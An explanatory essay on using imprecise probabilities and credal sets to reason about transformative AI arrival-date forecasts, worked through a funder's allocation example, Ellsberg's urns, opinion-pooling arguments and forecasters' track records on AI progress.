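# Imprecise Probabilities over Transformative AI Arrival Dates

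## What it means to hold a set of arrival-date forecasts

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of a civilisational shift. Nobody knows whether or when it will arrive, and well-informed forecasters give dates decades apart. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a single probability distribution over possible arrival years. Imprecise probability is a family of alternatives, the simplest of which uses a set of distributions without specifying which is right or how much weight each deserves.

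The idea of imprecise probability is much older than the question about AI. In 1854 George Boole doubted that every strength of expectation has a number, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) lists uses of the modern theory in statistics, engineering, economics and philosophy. The same doubt can affect decisions that depend on when AI arrives. A foundation that divides money between causes may find that its best grant depends on whether transformative AI is ten years away or fifty. The textbook advice is to put a probability on each case and maximise expected value, but the foundation may feel that it has no precise probabilities to use.

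### Forecasting a date

An arrival-date forecast spreads probability over future years, usually with some left over for "never". The mode is the most likely year. The median, or 50th percentile, is the year by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance of arrival, and the 10th percentile is the year by which they see a 10% chance. The cumulative probability at a given year is the chance of arrival in or before that year.

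These figures can be far apart. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's mode is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, his 10th percentile is 2027, and his 90th is a year after 2050. Ord also divides the distribution by American presidential term, giving 28% to the present term, 35% to the next and 13% to the one after. The cumulative probability is therefore 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037.

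Some forecasts come in two parts, which makes them easy to misread. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel gave the chance that most of its members would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80%. Supposing that it happens, the experts then gave 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. So 2050 is not their even-odds date. One has to multiply by 0.8, which gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and even odds fall somewhere between the last two. (Multiplying one median answer by another is rough, but it will do here.)

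The panel also used its own threshold, a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Ord's threshold is looser: AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

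### Why the date matters to a funder

Plenty of valuable work takes years to pay off. Ord mentions founding a research field, building an organisation and finishing a PhD, and he does the sums for a book. A book needs about five years from first plan to real influence. Ord sees about one chance in five that transformative AI comes within that time, so the project keeps roughly 80% of the value he would otherwise have given it. (Other things matter too, as he says. Work on AI safety may be worth more now, while few people do it.)

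The sum uses only the forecast's cumulative probability at the date by which the work must have produced results. It does not use Ord's median or the long tail, so an example with only two outcomes can capture much of the funder's problem.

A hypothetical funder has one budget and two programmes. The AI programme prepares for transformative AI and does most good if it comes soon. The long-horizon programme, perhaps a new academic field or a slow reform of institutions, is worthwhile only if decades remain. Arrival is early if it comes by the end of 2039, and late if it comes afterwards or never. The probability of early arrival is q. The table gives the good that the whole budget would do in each programme, in any unit the funder chooses.

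| | Early arrival | Late arrival | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI programme | 10 | 2 | 2 + 8q |
| Long-horizon programme | 0 | 8 | 8 − 8q |

Both programmes have an expected value of 5 at q = 0.375. This break-even probability is below one half because a funder gives up more by backing the long-horizon programme when arrival is early (10) than by backing the AI programme when arrival is late (6).

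Now let the funder divide the money, with a share x for the AI programme and the rest for the other. If returns are linear, so that the last dollar does as much good as the first, the expected value of the split is

x(2 + 8q) + (1 − x)(8 − 8q) = 8 − 8q + x(16q − 6).

The share x appears only in the last term, which is positive when q is above 0.375, so the best x is then 1. If q is below 0.375, the best x is 0. At q = 0.5 the AI programme is worth 6, compared with 4 for the alternative, so it gets the whole budget.

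Real funders rarely put everything in one place, but a divided budget does not by itself show imprecise beliefs, because diminishing returns can lead a funder with a single sharp probability to divide the money too. Suppose that each programme's yield grows with the square root of its share, so that a quarter of the budget does half the good of the whole. If x is the AI programme's share, then at q = 0.5 the funder maximises 6√x + 4√(1 − x). The maximum is where x/(1 − x) = (6/4)², so x is 9/13, or about 69%. That split is worth about 7.2, compared with 6 for putting everything into the AI programme.

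### Ellsberg's urns

So far we have taken q as given. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices in which many reasonable people do not act as if they had such a number.

The simplest case has two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black. The other also holds 100 balls, red and black, but in an unknown proportion. Most people who stand to win $100 on a red ball would rather draw from the first urn, and they still prefer it when the $100 is for a black ball instead. If we infer probabilities from these choices, the first implies that red has less than an even chance in the unknown urn, and the second implies the same of black. The two chances would then sum to less than 1, but they have to sum to 1 because every ball is red or black.

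His better-known case has a single urn with 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Each of four bets pays 1 if it wins and nothing if it loses.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | blue | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 |

People commonly prefer I to II and IV to III. Someone who maximises expected value would prefer I to II only if they thought red was more likely than blue. They would prefer IV to III only if they thought "blue or yellow" was more likely than "red or yellow", and since yellow is on both sides, that means thinking blue is more likely than red. No single probability distribution fits both preferences. Ellsberg tried his bets on leading economists and statisticians, and some kept these preferences after reflection, including Leonard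 Savage, whose own axioms of rational choice forbid them.

Decision theorists say a choice involves risk when the outcome is uncertain but the probabilities are known, as in bets I and IV. It involves ambiguity when the probabilities are unknown or only partly known, as in bets II and III.

How much the pattern proves is debatable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many experiments have found it, though some later ones suggest that it is rarer than people thought. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that people are merely carrying over a habit from ordinary life, where whoever offers a bet on an urn of secret composition may well have rigged it. That explanation seems weaker for arrival dates, since nobody is on the other side of the funder's bet. Still, the urn experiments show only that people can have a coherent-looking attitude that no single distribution can represent,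 and they leave open whether a funder should take that attitude to AI.

### Credal sets and their expectations

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that represents someone's beliefs. For the urn with 90 marbles, it contains every distribution that gives red 1/3 and divides the remaining 2/3 between blue and yellow. Writers on the subject often picture the set as a committee whose members each have precise probabilities, with the whole committee representing the believer's state of mind. Mahtani, in *Imprecise Probabilities*, explains that whatever is true of every member is true of the believer, and that where the members conflict, there is no answer to what the believer thinks. Suppose every member gives snow in London on New Year's Day a probability of no more than 0.4, and a higher probability than snow on Midsummer's Day. Then the believer's credence in the winter snow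 is no more than 0.4 and she thinks it likelier than the summer snow, although she may not give either an exact probability.

Each member of the set assigns an expected value to each option. An option's lower expectation is the smallest of these values, and its upper expectation is the largest. Bet II has a lower expectation of 0 and an upper expectation of 2/3. Both are 2/3 for bet IV, because every member assigns the same total probability to blue and yellow, however it divides that total between them.

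With only two outcomes, a credal set over arrival dates reduces to a set of values for q. Suppose, for illustration, that it contains every value from 0.3 to 0.5, though a defensible range is harder to establish. The AI programme is then worth 4.4 at q = 0.3 and 6 at q = 0.5, while the long-horizon programme is worth 5.6 and 4 at the same values.

| | At q = 0.3 | At q = 0.5 | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
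|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI programme | 4.4 | 6 | 4.4 | 6 |
| Long-horizon programme | 5.6 | 4 | 4 | 5.6 |

The members of the set disagree about which programme is better, but the last two columns hide this. The AI programme has both the higher lower expectation and the higher upper expectation, yet the long-horizon programme is ahead by 1.2 at q = 0.3, while the AI programme is ahead by 2 at q = 0.5. The columns hide the disagreement because the two programmes reach their low points at opposite ends of the range. The encyclopedia warns that, in general, upper and lower figures leave out part of what the set contains.

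### Breadth, instability and imprecision

People who say that they are "very uncertain" about AI timelines can mean several things, and only one of them is a credal set.

A forecaster may have a single broad distribution. Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100, which covers almost anything a funder might plan for, but his distribution still gives a single value of q. His median of 2038 puts at least half the probability before the end of 2039, so q is at least 0.5. If Ord were the funder in the example, the AI programme would be worth at least 6 to him and the other at most 4, which would settle his choice if returns were linear. If we treat Kokotajlo's threshold as transformative AI, his forecast makes q at least 0.76 and the gap far wider. If we treat the expert panel's threshold the same way, its q is roughly 0.2 and the long-horizon programme is better, by 6.4 to 3.6. All three forecasts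 are broad, but each gives a definite ranking because expected value already accounts for uncertainty about the year.

A forecaster may also have a best guess that they expect to change. Forecasters often revise their estimates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 within about three months. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt roughly doubles his probability that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a bit under 30%, and warns that his guesses are unstable on reflection. He still gives precise figures. He expects that rounding them to the nearest 5% or 10% would make his forecasts a little worse, and he sees no conflict between that and being likely to change his mind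 soon.

Gregory Lewis defends this practice as a general policy in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*. He advises keeping the exact number and adding how far it might move, as in "0.37, but an hour's thought could halve or double it". He mainly objects to rounding and vague wording because they discard information. He also thinks that someone who has to act today should act on the unrounded guess, however shaky, because it is still the most accurate estimate available.

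Suppose the funder follows him, has a best guess of q = 0.4, and expects a month's study to move it to 0.3 or 0.5 with equal probability. Today the AI programme is ahead of the long-horizon programme by 5.2 to 4.8. The instability matters because it gives the funder a reason to study before spending. After the month, the funder would choose either the long-horizon programme at 5.6 or the AI programme at 6, for an average of 5.8, compared with 5.2 from choosing today. If the money had to be spent today, the funder would still choose the AI programme.

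The encyclopedia compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses with a coin that nobody has ever tossed. Someone with precise probabilities may give heads 0.5 in both cases and still represent the difference between them, since one more head would hardly change the first probability but would change the second a good deal. This difference in resilience cannot explain why anyone should prefer to bet on the first coin for a single toss, because the expected values are the same. Those who find that preference reasonable have a reason to use more than a single distribution, while those who think it a mistake can stop at Lewis's position.

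In *Should you go with your best guess?*, Anthony DiGiovanni insists that a credal set represents a suspension of judgement, not a wider confidence interval or a range containing some truer credence that more thought would find. For the funder whose values of q run from 0.3 to 0.5, the comparison is unsettled because the AI programme's advantage runs from −1.2 to +2 and no further fact about the funder's beliefs picks a point in between.

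This differs from a tie, which a small bonus would break. If the long-horizon programme yields 0.1 more whatever happens, a funder with a single q of exactly 0.375, who was indifferent at 5 against 5, now prefers the long-horizon programme. For the funder with the set, the AI programme's advantage now runs from −1.3 to +1.9, so the choice is still unsettled. Small pieces of evidence also leave it unsettled. If a news item raises every member by 0.01, the range becomes 0.31 to 0.51, which still contains 0.375.

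A set leaves the comparison unsettled only when it has members on both sides of the break-even probability, 0.375. If q were between 0.4 and 0.7 in every member, the AI programme would come out ahead in all of them. This makes one complaint that DiGiovanni takes seriously, that a set replaces one arbitrary number with two arbitrary endpoints, less serious. Moving the lower endpoint from 0.3 to 0.28, for example, does not change the result of the comparison. An arbitrary endpoint would be more troubling if it were close to 0.375.

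Some members of the set may seem more plausible than others, which suggests that the funder should weight them and take the average. Doing so turns the set back into one distribution, and the decision then depends on the weights. Equal weights on 0.3 and 0.5 give q = 0.4, and the AI programme wins. Weights of 70% on the lower value and 30% on the higher give 0.36, and it loses by 4.88 to 5.12. The funder therefore needs a reason to prefer one pair of weights over the other. DiGiovanni replies that a person who had such a reason would not have needed the set, and that intuitions about the weights are often as indeterminate as the original judgement. That seems right, but it makes the case for a set conditional, because anyone who can defend the weights should use them and go back to a single q.

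The funder still has to allocate the money, and a behaviourist will say that the final choice reveals which programme the funder really thought better. The bonus of 0.1 is a reply to this objection, since a hidden preference for one programme and a hidden tie would each show up differently as the bonus grew. DiGiovanni adds that a person can choose on other grounds, such as a duty to people alive now, without pretending that the expected values decided the choice. A funder who wants the forecasts themselves to determine the allocation needs a decision rule designed for sets of forecasts, and the available rules do not all agree.

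## Does disagreement among forecasters justify a set?

An obvious reason to hold a set of values for q is that competent forecasters disagree about it. If one expert puts q at 0.2 and another at 0.8, the funder could keep both values, or average them to 0.5 and continue maximising expected value. Before choosing, it helps to know how much the forecasters really disagree, since some of them are forecasting different things.

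### The forecasts in late 2026

Two well-known forecasters recently gave probabilities for the same event. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, recorded a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and published it on 27 November. They discussed an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that it soon yields systems more competent than any human expert. Patel puts Erdil's probability of this before 2029 at around 20% and Kokotajlo's above 50%. (Erdil's own words were 10% to 20%.)

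Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over how far AI can improve itself with a fixed stock of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real data. An intelligence explosion would require better AI to keep producing better AI research through many orders of magnitude before the process stalled, and Erdil sees too little evidence to be confident that this would happen. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects a large acceleration to follow, and thinks it would soon remove present weaknesses such as AI's need for large amounts of data.

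Other forecasters use other thresholds. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has shortened his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower threshold, which he calls "minimal AGI", and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. The Decoder, in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, describes minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel its AGI questions in the spring, and also asked superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting geopolitical events.

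| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | In two to three years |
| Legg | Undated interview | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
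| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

Forecasters' dates differ partly because they define AGI differently. Legg expects full AGI, which could devise new scientific theories or compose symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrives around 2028, full AGI would follow in roughly 2031 to 2034. Hassabis has something close to full AGI in mind and expects it by about 2029. He therefore expects full AGI several years earlier than Legg does, even though Legg's date for minimal AGI is earlier than Hassabis's date.

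Wording also affects the answers within the expert panel. The same experts rated AI's likely impact in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. On average they gave a 24% chance to a "technology of the millennium", comparable to agriculture, and 11% to the level above it, comparable to the rise of humans. Together these give a 35% chance of outcomes that sound much like transformative AI, whereas the experts' answers on AGI imply only 20% by 2039. The comparison is rough, because the 35% is a sum of averages and the 20% a product of medians. But the AGI question required a commercial product, a ceiling on running costs and the agreement of most of the panel, and the world could change a great deal before all these conditions were met.

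The age of a forecast matters too. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Some of the gap between the panel and the forecasts of October and November may exist simply because they were made months apart.

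Ord suggests another source of spurious disagreement. If one person says that AI could transform the world within a few years and another says that ten or twenty years is more likely, both may be describing the same broad distribution, such as Ord's own.

None of this removes the disagreement. Differences of three to six years between definitions are too small to explain the gap between 2029 and 2050, and Kokotajlo and Erdil gave different probabilities for the same event by the same date. According to Patel, they agreed that the difference was not huge and that the world needs a plan in either case. The difference may matter even less to the funder, who needs a probability for 2039. If full automation counts as transformative, Erdil's median of 2040 puts his q not far below one half.

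### Ord's case for one broad distribution

Ord responds to lasting expert disagreement by holding a single broad distribution, and his Forethought essay gives two reasons. First, anyone with a narrow range of dates has to assume that equally well-informed people, many with knowledge from other fields, are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly. Between peers, though, the other person sees more clearly about half the time. Second, most of the experts' own distributions are already broad.

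Ord illustrates this with forecasts that Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra made in 2023 of when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions had similar shapes and overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks one "could do a lot worse" than a mixture of the three. In an equal mixture, the probability of each year is the average of the three probabilities for that year. If one expert is nearly sure of 2030 and another of 2050, an equal mixture gives each year a probability of about one half, while averaging the dates gives 2040, which both experts think unlikely.

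Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts have moved closer together since 2023, with Kokotajlo's getting later and Erdil's earlier. This gives the mixture some support, because a funder who averaged the two forecasts in 2023 would have moved in the right direction from either one, at least judging by the forecasters' current views.

Ord's first reason counts against narrow distributions, but a credal set can consist entirely of broad ones. A funder who keeps all three forecasts from 2023 is not being overconfident about any of them. Concluding that the funder should adopt a single distribution requires another premise, presumably that peers' forecasts deserve equal weight or that the funder needs one number to act on.

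One reader who replied to Ord on a discussion forum doubted that deferring to other experts should change a forecast much. This reader gave about a 25% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Taking other experts' opinions into account made the distribution a bit wider and the median later, but it also added probability to very early dates, and the reader thought the net effect hardly mattered. The reader considered the arguments for short timelines good, though they were not clear-cut and there was no consensus on them.

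Kelly (2010) offers philosophical support for this attitude in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*. He rejects the view that peers must always split the difference, and holds that the right response depends on both the original evidence and the fact that people disagree about it. Two people who are equally reliable in general are in different positions if only one of them has assessed the original evidence correctly. This view offers some reassurance to a forecaster who has worked through the arguments, but it is much less useful to a funder who consulted forecasters because assessing the arguments directly was too hard.

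To prevent "deference cascades", the same reader usually publishes figures close to the view they held before deferring to anyone. If some forecasters do this and others first move towards their colleagues, the published numbers are not comparable. Averaging them counts some opinions twice, and their spread understates the original disagreement.

### The case for keeping the forecasts apart

In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana defend sets using a distinction from the philosopher Isaac Levi. People can reach a consensus at the end of an inquiry, after evidence has settled their dispute, or look for common ground at the beginning. Two historians who disagree about whether a letter is genuine can start from what they both believe and leave the question of the letter open.

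Levi treats probabilities in a similar way. Someone who suspends judgement between two distributions keeps both available for reasoning and decision, and rules out only what everyone rules out. If one expert puts q at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, they agree that it is not below 0.2 or above 0.8. Their average, 0.5, may be a sensible compromise, but on this view it is not a shared opinion, because neither of them believes it.

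Philosophers disagree about which probabilities between the two forecasters' own should be in the set. Levi includes every weighted average of the two, because each is a possible resolution of the conflict and someone who suspends judgement should not rule it out in advance. Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, would permit the averages but not require them.

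Elkin and Wheeler also argue from betting prices. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.4 will pay up to 40 cents for a bet that returns €1 if it rains, and will sell the same bet for 40 cents or more. A colleague with a probability of 0.55 will buy or sell at 55 cents. When they discover that they disagree, the colleague learns that 55 cents may be too much to pay, and the first forecaster learns that 40 cents may be too little to accept. Neither has reason to think the other less reliable, so both should now buy at no more than 40 cents and sell at no less than 55. A set containing 0.4 and 0.55 has these prices as its lower and upper expectations.

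Elkin (2021) extends the idea to groups in *Regret Averse Opinion Aggregation*. He thinks a group should not trade at prices its members regret. Suppose two experts with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 settle on 0.5. They will then buy a bet that pays $1 for 50 cents, though one of them values it at 20 cents, and sell it for 50 cents, though the other values it at 80. If they keep both opinions, they will pay at most 20 cents, sell for at least 80, and not trade at prices in between.

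This is a good reason to be cautious about bets that one can refuse. But the funder can't refuse to choose if the budget has to be spent. At q = 0.2, the AI programme is worth 3.6 and the long-horizon programme 6.4, while at q = 0.8 they are worth 8.4 and 1.6. Whichever programme gets the money, one of the experts will think the other programme should have had it. Keeping both opinions records that conflict but gives the funder no way to avoid it.

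### What averaging does to independence

The most technical objection to averaging is that it can make events dependent even when every expert considers them independent. Suppose expert A gives a probability of 0.8 to early arrival and 0.8 to a major war, expert B gives 0.2 to each, and both treat the two events as independent. A's probability for both happening is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and B's is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Averaging the experts' probabilities gives 0.5 for each event and 0.34 for both, whereas independence would require 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for both.

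| | A | B | Average | Independent events at 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival and war | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Early arrival, no war | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Late arrival and war | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Late arrival, no war | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

The average gives each event a probability of 0.5 but gives the pair 0.34, where independence would require 0.25. If a funder adopts the average and then learns that war has broken out, they should raise q from 0.5 to 0.34/0.5 = 0.68. If they learn instead that there will be no war, they should lower q to 0.16/0.5 = 0.32, which is below the break-even probability, and move the whole budget to the long-horizon programme. Both experts would find this baffling, since neither thinks war has any bearing on the date.

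The funder would even pay to learn in advance whether there will be a war. Without that knowledge, the AI programme is worth 6. With it, the funder would back the AI programme, worth 7.44, if there is a war and the long-horizon programme, worth 5.44, if there is not, for an average of 6.44. The knowledge is therefore worth 0.44 to the averager, although both experts would call it useless for this decision.

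Elkin and Wheeler describe two meteorologists who disagree about tomorrow's rain and about a biased coin but agree that the coin has nothing to do with the rain. If they average their distributions, they should be willing to pay to see the coin land before forecasting the weather. If they price some bets by the average and others by independence, a gambler can offer them four bets that each look fair on one of these bases but together lose money in expectation. They can avoid this loss by using the average consistently, but then they should still be willing to pay to see the coin land. Elkin and Wheeler conclude that resolving a disagreement should preserve a shared judgement of irrelevance, provided that nobody changes their mind about it on discovering the disagreement.

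Averaging connects war and early arrival because war would be evidence that A is the better forecaster. A gave war a probability of 0.8 and B gave it 0.2, so if war happens, their weights shift from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2. The averaged probability of early arrival, q, then rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Such a connection would be silly for a coin and the weather, but Elkin and Wheeler describe a case where it is reasonable. Two urns have the same contents, either 99 red balls and one white or 99 white and one red. One person is sure that most of the balls are red, and the other is sure that most are white. Each at first thinks that a draw from one urn is irrelevant to the other urn, but once they learn that they disagree, a single draw becomes excellent evidence about both. Arrival dates and wars probably fall somewhere between these cases. Someone who foresaw a war may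 have better judgement in general, though hardly enough to justify moving q by 0.18.

A funder who thinks the connection is spurious can remove it without a set by averaging the forecasters' probabilities for each event and multiplying the two averages, which gives 0.25. Stewart and Ojea Quintana cite a theorem that shows why this cannot be a general method. Suppose a method must always preserve independence and must also set the group's probability for each event using only the members' probabilities for that event. If there are at least three mutually exclusive events, the only single-distribution method that meets both requirements is to copy one member every time. Multiplying the averages breaks the second requirement, but that seems a minor drawback when the funder has only one pair of events to consider.

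A set containing only A and B keeps the independence, since both members have it. If the funder adds all the weighted averages, as Levi would, the set also includes the distribution in the "Average" column. But the range of q remains 0.2 to 0.8 whether or not war breaks out, so the news still doesn't help settle the decision. Stewart and Ojea Quintana consider this weaker property a sensible replacement for independence.

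### Whether to publish a range

Forecasters face the same choice. In a series of online comments to the *AI 2027* forecasters, DiGiovanni objected to publishing a single distribution for unprecedented events, on which forecasters get little feedback and peers keep disagreeing. He complained that the forecasters had no good reason to settle on one figure for the median, not that their distributions were too narrow.

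Suppose a modeller is unsure whether the median of some input should be 40 or 50. If no reason favours either number, or if there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them, DiGiovanni advises including both and everything in between. Some numbers can still be excluded. He trusts his own sense that a median of 2060 for AGI is unreasonable, because it draws on a lot of reading about the subject, but he would not trust the same sense in someone new to the field.

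One critic replied that this argued against having probabilities for any unprecedented event, not just transformative AI, and that a range of probabilities is not itself a probability, just as a range of numbers is not a number. Someone who holds a range cannot even state a median. DiGiovanni answered that his beliefs were still quantitative, and that the range should widen gradually as events become less familiar. He worried that readers would take "imprecise" to mean he thought nothing could be said.

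An *AI 2027* co-author asked what DiGiovanni would like discussions of timelines to look like. The co-author agreed that nobody can estimate the inputs with high precision and that a lot of disagreement will remain, but thought the work was still valuable. In their view, it offered new frameworks for thinking about timelines, and its numbers made the reasoning behind the forecast clearer to readers than words would have. DiGiovanni agreed about the frameworks. He asked whether the forecasters accepted imprecision in principle and published precise figures only as an illustration. If so, he thought the figures might mislead.

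Both sides have a point, and for a funder they do not differy very much. A modeller with explicit inputs can run the model with both 40 and 50 to see whether the choice matters. If q is above 0.375 both times, the funder can ignore the problem. If q is 0.3 in one run and 0.45 in the other, a single published figure of 0.38 would hide what the funder most needs to know, which is that the decision depends on that choice.

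### From their disagreement to the funder's beliefs

DiGiovanni's modeller has a range of probabilities because the modeller's own reasons are not enough to pick a single one. Disagreement among several people does not automatically justify such a range for one person. Two historians looking for common ground have to represent both of their views, but the funder has no such duty to the forecasters and can treat their forecasts as evidence, like readings from several thermometers.

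Stewart and Ojea Quintana use this distinction, which they accept, to answer the decision theorist Robert Nau. Nau objects that if we pool opinions by collecting them into a set, the set can only grow as more people join, and better-informed people get no extra weight. Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that common ground shrinks as more people have to share it, but that an outsider who thinks some experts are better informed should treat those experts' opinions as stronger evidence. This seems to concede most of what a funder would want from Nau's objection.

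Whether the experts share their evidence also matters. Suppose two experts both started at q = 0.5 and now both say 0.7. If they read the same reports, the second opinion adds little and 0.7 may be about right. If each found an independent piece of evidence, each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, which brings q to 49/58, or about 0.84. A set made from the experts' answers would contain only 0.7. So when experts have different evidence, a set of their opinions can look cautious and still exclude the right answer.

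AI forecasters presumably share much of their evidence, since they can all read the same benchmark results and one another's essays. If so, nine forecasters who agree may provide little more evidence than one, and giving them nine-tenths of the weight in an average puts too much confidence in their view. A set avoids this error because it does not depend on how many people hold each opinion. For the same reason, however, a single outlier can leave any funder who admits every opinion undecided. If nine experts say 0.5 and one says 0.2, the average is 0.47, which favours the AI programme, while the set runs from 0.2 to 0.5 and leaves the choice unsettled. Elkin and Wheeler themselves say that an outlier facing nine peers may do best to join the majority.

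If one expert is more reliable, the funder can use that fact without knowing exactly how much more reliable. Let w be the weight on the expert who says 0.8, with the rest on the expert who says 0.2. Then q = 0.2 + 0.6w, which is above the break-even probability whenever w is more than about 0.29. If the funder can say only that w is between 0.4 and 0.7, q is between 0.44 and 0.62, and the AI programme is better across the whole range. DiGiovanni is right that such weights are often indeterminate, but the funder may still be able to set bounds on them, and in this case the bounds are narrow enough to settle the choice. If the funder can say only that w is between 0.2 and 0.4, q is between 0.32 and 0.44, which includes the break-even probability, so the choice remains open.

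The experts' disagreement therefore justifies a set only to the extent that the funder cannot judge between them, and the resulting set will often be narrower than the spread of their forecasts. The funder has some evidence for judging between them. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than AI experts had, while company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic.

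## Does the forecasters' track record justify a set?

A funder deciding how far to trust a forecaster will look at how earlier forecasts turned out. The usual test is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time and the true value falls inside their 80% intervals about 80% of the time.

Forecasters may tend to err in one direction, for example by always putting AI milestones too late, or they may give intervals so narrow that the truth often falls outside them on either side. A single distribution can be adjusted to correct both problems. The best argument for a credal set is therefore that the forecasters' record, even if excellent, concerns questions unlike the funder's.

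### The record on AI progress

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts and himself with what had happened since early 2025. Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which he had joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
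| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers: median about 2054 | September 2026 |

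The last forecast came from a survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers in December 2024. Todd gave the event a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He thinks it would have been wise to read company leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months.

Todd blames his misses mainly on one judgement. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says he had corrected this by the end of 2025 and did better afterwards. If the persistence of the fast trend explains most of the misses, the table contains less evidence than its length suggests, because the misses are closer to a single observation than to five.

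An older test had a stricter design because participants answered a fixed list of questions in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in the various risks. Four questions concerned AI: scores on three benchmarks, and the year an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. For the Olympiad, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

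The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So they did not underrate new technology in general. An analysis for Open Philanthropy found a similar split in AI forecasts on the website Metaculus, where benchmark scores exceeded the forecasts while computing power and publication counts fell short of them.

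Some forecasters learn from such misses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters badly underestimated benchmark progress. By the second year the AI experts had improved, but the superforecasters had not.

Other groups did well from the start. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey whose median respondent expected a FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of 2025. The result was 40.7%. The same respondents' forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, was too high, at 88% when the best model reached 81%. A funder therefore cannot apply one correction to all forecasters.

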